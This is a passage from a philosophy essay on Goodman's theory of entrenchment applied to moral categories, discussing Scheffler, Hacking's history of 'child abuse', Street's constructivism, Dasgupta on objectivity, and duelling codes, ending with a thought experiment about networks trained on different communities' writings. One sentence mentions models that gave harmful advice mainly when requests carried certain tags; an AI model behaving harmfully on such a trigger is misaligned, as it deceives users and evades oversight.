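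The 1978 book is about science, perception and art and has little to do with morality, but one can extend its argument to moral codes. A moral code sorts acts into kinds, and on Goodman's view it could be right without being reducible to physics. In his review of the book, Quine rejected this equality between physics and other versions. He held that only a physical theory is literally a version of the world, because nothing happens, not even the flicker of a thought, without some change in microphysical states. As Kammer recounts, Goodman replied that one might as well claim that no microphysical state changes without some perception or conception.

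Putnam's better reply was that a physical theory would not describe an aesthetic experience as such. The same seems true of cruelty. A complete physical record of the children burning the cat would include every change in the flames and in the cat's nerves, but would not group the act with bear-baiting rather than with surgery. Quine may be right that physics covers every event, but it doesn't follow that the categories of physics are the only ones worth using.

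### Did we make the stars?

Israel Scheffler, who had helped Goodman revise the override rule, accepted that there are many right versions but denied that we make worlds. He pointed out that Goodman used "world" sometimes for a version and sometimes for the things a version describes. People make versions, including the word "star" and the theories that contain it, but stars had been shining for billions of years before there were people.

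Goodman replied by asking which features of the stars we did not make. People made the Big Dipper by picking out seven stars and ignoring their neighbours, and he thought they made stars in much the same way, by marking off some parts of the universe as single objects. The stars are older than we are, he said, because our version of the universe's history places them before us.

Scheffler has the stronger argument in this exchange. Our decision to group seven stars explains why they share a name, but it doesn't explain why any of them shines. The same distinction between a word's standing and a thing's properties also undermined the complaint that "cruel" depends on habits of speech.

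It is harder to tell whether people made moral kinds than whether they made the stars. People made the word "cruel" but not the pain of a tormented dog, which would hurt whatever anyone called it. If wrongness is like the pain, Scheffler's point applies to it too, and people did not make it. If it is more like the Big Dipper, a grouping that reflects our interests, then the people who drew up the moral categories largely made it. They could still be wrong about it, just as someone can be wrong in thinking that the Pole Star belongs to the Big Dipper. Irrealism is therefore easier to believe about moral kinds than about stars, but a person who accepts it only for moral kinds has given up the parity with physics.

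### How "child abuse" became a kind

Ian Hacking's 1992 paper "World-Making by Kind-Making" took up Goodman's idea of worldmaking. Hacking later shortened and adapted the paper for *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). His example was child abuse, a category that almost everyone now takes for granted. Lambert, in *Hacking and Human Kinds*, notes that Hacking's evidence dates the current concept to about 1961. Victorian reformers had campaigned against "cruelty to children" but did not consider it a medical matter. In 1962 Henry Kempe and other doctors in Denver published a paper on "the battered-child syndrome". They described children, mostly under three, whose X-rays showed healing fractures that their parents' stories could not explain. By the end of the 1960s every American state had a law on reporting such injuries.

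Doctors and social workers used the new category to make predictions. They expected a parent who had broken a child's arm to injure the child again, and children who were beaten to beat their own children as adults. These predictions are projections in Goodman's sense, and by his standard the category became entrenched within about two decades.

Over the same period, the term "child abuse" came to cover more. A federal law of 1974 included neglect, mental injury and sexual abuse, and by the late 1970s the term made many people think first of incest. Hacking wrote that people had been changing the definition of abuse "almost unwittingly", and had revised their moral codes accordingly. The term seems to have kept its authority as its extension grew, which is awkward for Goodman. On his theory, predictions about battered toddlers should not help entrench the wider class that the 1974 law described.

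The category also changed the people it described. Adults who had thought of their childhoods as strict or unhappy came to believe that their parents had abused them. A mother who had read that abused children become abusers might begin to fear her own temper. Hacking called this kind of feedback a looping effect. In an older case that Lambert mentions, nineteenth-century governments classified the motives for suicide and so helped to create some of the practices around it, including the suicide note. Hacking even suggested that there may be "no stable object, child abuse, to have knowledge about", a line that Berk quotes in a master's thesis.

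Hacking never claimed that the new category created the harm, though. He wrote that people do many of the same vile things to children as they did a century ago, and parents were breaking their children's bones long before Kempe published his paper. So the case supports constructivism about the classification, and to some extent about the people who came to understand themselves through it. It does not show that beating a toddler became wrong in 1962, which hardly anyone believes.

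### Truths that depend on what people value

Metaethical constructivists go further, because their claim is about moral truth as well as moral categories. The American philosopher Sharon Street holds that someone has a reason to do something if this follows from her evaluative standpoint (everything she values) together with the ordinary facts. Street thinks the nature of valuing settles what follows from a person's values. If a woman says she wants above all to save her sick child and knows that only one drug will do it, but sees no reason to get the drug, then she does not really value saving the child.

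On this view people can be wrong about their reasons. A father who values his son's happiness, and beats him because he thinks it will make the boy happy, is mistaken about the facts. But mistakes are relative to a standpoint. Street discusses an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people and whose values are perfectly consistent. She accepts that he has reason to do it, though the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. Christine Korsgaard, another constructivist, thinks that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality, so even this Caligula would be wrong.

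Street needs only one part of the parity, the claim that people can be wrong about truths that depend on them. She does not need Goodman's premise about past use, since on her view a person's reasons depend on that person's values rather than on the history of their words. She also rejects full parity with physics. In her best-known argument, from 2006, she points out that natural selection favoured ancestors who perceived cliffs and predators correctly, because the others tended to die young. Selection also favoured parents who cared for their children, but it would have done so whether or not caring was good independently of what anyone valued. This argument works only if cliffs and predators are independent of us in a way that values are not.

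Street comes closer to Goodman on reasons for belief, because she thinks these also depend on the believer's standpoint. If she is right, "We should expect the next emerald to be green" is on a par with "We should not torment dogs", since both concern what people have reason to believe or do. "Copper conducts electricity" is not on a par with either, because it is not about reasons. For a constructivist like Street, the useful comparison is therefore between the norms of induction and the norms of morality.

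### Is objectivity itself a norm?

Realists about physics would reply that "electron" is the right concept for anyone to use, whatever they value. Dasgupta (2025) argues in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* that this reply commits them to a norm that nobody made.

He distinguishes two ways in which a judgement can be objective. The first concerns its truth. A footballer is off-side, roughly, if she is closer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player when a team-mate passes to her. Whether she is off-side depends only on where the players are standing, not on the referee's tastes. The second concerns the concepts in the judgement. In 1866 the rule referred to the third-last opponent, and today's concept is the right one for a referee only because people prefer the game it produces. If "Electrons are negatively charged" is more objective than a judgement about off-side,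 it must be right for everyone to think in terms of electrons, whatever suits us.

Dasgupta had already asked why anyone should theorise with Lewis's natural properties rather than grue-like ones. He now imagines a community, the Gruesters, who think in terms of grue and have their own standard of rightness, "gright", which favours such concepts. Whoever is judging, it is true that "green" is right and that "grue" is gright. He concludes that only a basic normative fact, which does not consist in facts of any other kind, could make our standard the correct one.

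Dasgupta does not believe in such facts, so he concludes there is no such objectivity. He thinks objectivity about truth has the same problem, because it requires a line between the thinker and the world that is more than one we happen to draw. Even Korsgaard's moral truths, which no agent could escape, would be subjective on his account, because they would hold in virtue of what it is to be an agent.

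This challenges anyone who thinks physics is objective in the demanding sense but finds moral norms too strange to believe in, because, according to Dasgupta, the objectivity of physics would require a norm of the same sort. The weak point is his assumption that if some concepts match the world's own divisions, they are by definition the right ones to use. A follower of Lewis could claim only that electrons really are alike, and treat whether anyone ought to care as a separate question. Physics would then still be objective in a weaker sense, in which "cruel" might not be.

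### Two old codes

Nobody has ever met a Gruester, but people with different moral histories often meet. In about 1800, if one European army officer publicly called another a liar, the code of honour made it wrong for the insulted man to refuse a duel. Under a code based on harm, it would be wrong for him to accept, since one of them might die over an insult. Entrenchment can rule out "grong" in both codes, because nobody has ever used it in either. But it doesn't rule out "dishonourable" or "harmful", since both have been used for centuries.

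The conflict is between "Refusing a challenge is always wrong" and "Refusing a challenge is always permissible", not between the words "dishonourable" and "harmless", since a refusal can be both. As with the vegetarian and the butcher, both sides use the same long-established words, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. We can't even decide whether the hypotheses are open. If we accept both communities' verdicts as evidence, each hypothesis has counterexamples. If we accept neither set of verdicts, neither hypothesis has any support. If we accept only one side's, we have already chosen a code.

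The theory also didn't determine the shape of the next emerald, but a gemmologist can wait and look at the stone. The officer has to answer the challenge by morning, and no one will learn from his answer which code was right.

Entrenchment also seems to favour old concepts over reforming ones. A father in 1900 who beat his son until a bone broke could call it chastisement, a word with a long history, whereas "child abuse" was not yet used in its present sense. The later success of "child abuse" shows that new moral categories can become entrenched quickly, but so can harmful ones. In the early twentieth century, American psychologists confidently projected "feeble-minded", predicting that the children of people they classified this way would be feeble-minded too. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise such people by force. "Child abuse" and "feeble-minded"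 had similar early histories, and a theory based only on history of use gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Can anything in the theory favour reform?

Goodman allowed new concepts to inherit entrenchment from parent concepts. "Form of cruelty" is a parent of "child abuse" because it applies to the class of abusive acts, as it does to the class of acts of tormenting animals. This helps explain why people found the new category easy to use. But inherited entrenchment could favour "child abuse" only over another new term, not over an established one like "chastisement". A defender of the honour code can also find parents, such as "form of disgrace", for his new terms.

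Overhypotheses help the reformer more. Most people in 1900 already believed that anyone who broke a small child's arm in anger did wrong, and they accepted, at least in general terms, that acts alike in what they do to the victim are alike in wrongness. Together these beliefs supported the conclusion that a father who broke his own child's arm did wrong. But many people also believed that a father may do things to his own children that a stranger may not. On Goodman's rules a more specific overhypothesis outweighs a vaguer one, so this belief, which was specific to families and well entrenched, should have won. The officer's critics face a similar difficulty, because the honour code has its own overhypotheses, such as that acts alike in what they do to a man's reputation are alike in wrongness.

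Wide reflective equilibrium is the most promising answer. Those who defended the father's privilege probably also believed that he used it for the child's good, and X-rays of small children with several fractures made that hard to believe. The honour code may be open to a similar challenge. Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that such codes develop among herders, whose animals are easy to steal and who cannot rely on the law for protection. A man who learns this, and who can rely on the police, may decide that a reputation for violence is no longer worth risking his life for. Or he may keep the code, because knowing where a value came from does not force anyone to give it up.

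Goodman could accept this answer, since he wanted "leeway for progress" and described good practice as habit that people keep revising when it fails them or when someone invents something better. He also thought that a new set of categories has to be justified by what people can do with it, so that recommending one is "less like arguing than selling". This describes what Kempe did quite well. However, the feeble-mindedness experts also persuaded people to adopt their categories, and we fault them because their claims about heredity were false and they did terrible harm. Once we use reasons of this kind, past use is only where our thinking starts, and the argument no longer depends much on the premise that made "cruel" and "conducts electricity" companions.

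Even wide reflection may not lead everyone to the same moral views. Rawls left open whether it would, and Street expects that people who start from very different values may have different reasons even after reflecting. If so, a constructivist can still say that moral judgments are true or mistaken within each standpoint, but she has no further standard for calling one of two fully considered standpoints mistaken.

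### Two networks, two communities

Suppose developers train two networks of the same design. One learns from the letters, memoirs and court records of a society of duellists, and the other from the writings of a community that judges acts by the harm they do. Both networks classify theft as wrong and copper as a conductor. When a user describes the officer's situation, the first network classifies the refusal as wrong and the second classifies the duel as wrong. Each has extended "wrong" to a new case correctly by the standards of its community, and more training on the same kind of text would only make each more reliable by those standards.

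Observation can correct some of what they have learned. The first network might predict that an officer who refuses a duel will lose his friends, and a historian could check this against records of officers who refused. If the prediction is right, the second network should make it too once it has the same records. Making that prediction would not change the second network's verdict, because whether a man will lose his friends is a different question from whether he ought to fight.

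Training a third network on both collections would not help either. It would probably learn to recognise which community a passage came from and continue it in kind, much as Saxena's models gave harmful advice mainly when a request mentioned certain tags. Without such a clue, its verdict would tend to follow the community that supplied more of the text. If the amount of past use settled which moral concepts were right, a community could make its code right by writing more than its neighbours, which is absurd. Goodman could reply that there are two practices rather than one divided practice, and that each makes its own categories right. This avoids the absurdity, but the officer's question then has two answers.

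Members of real communities also disagree with one another, and wide reflection can draw on those disagreements. Clergymen preached against duelling for as long as gentlemen practised it, and the first network's training text would include their sermons as well as the memoirs. A reader could use the network to find where the duellists' principles clash with their other judgements, such as the judgement that a man should not leave his children fatherless over a trifle. She would still have to decide which to revise, since the network predicts only what a member of that society would be likely to write. A second reader could do the same with the other network, and the two readers might well end up agreeing about duels. If they did not, Goodman and Street would have to allow that both might have reasoned correctly. By contrast, if the networks disagreed about whether copper conducts electricity,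 the readers could settle the question by testing a copper wire with a battery.
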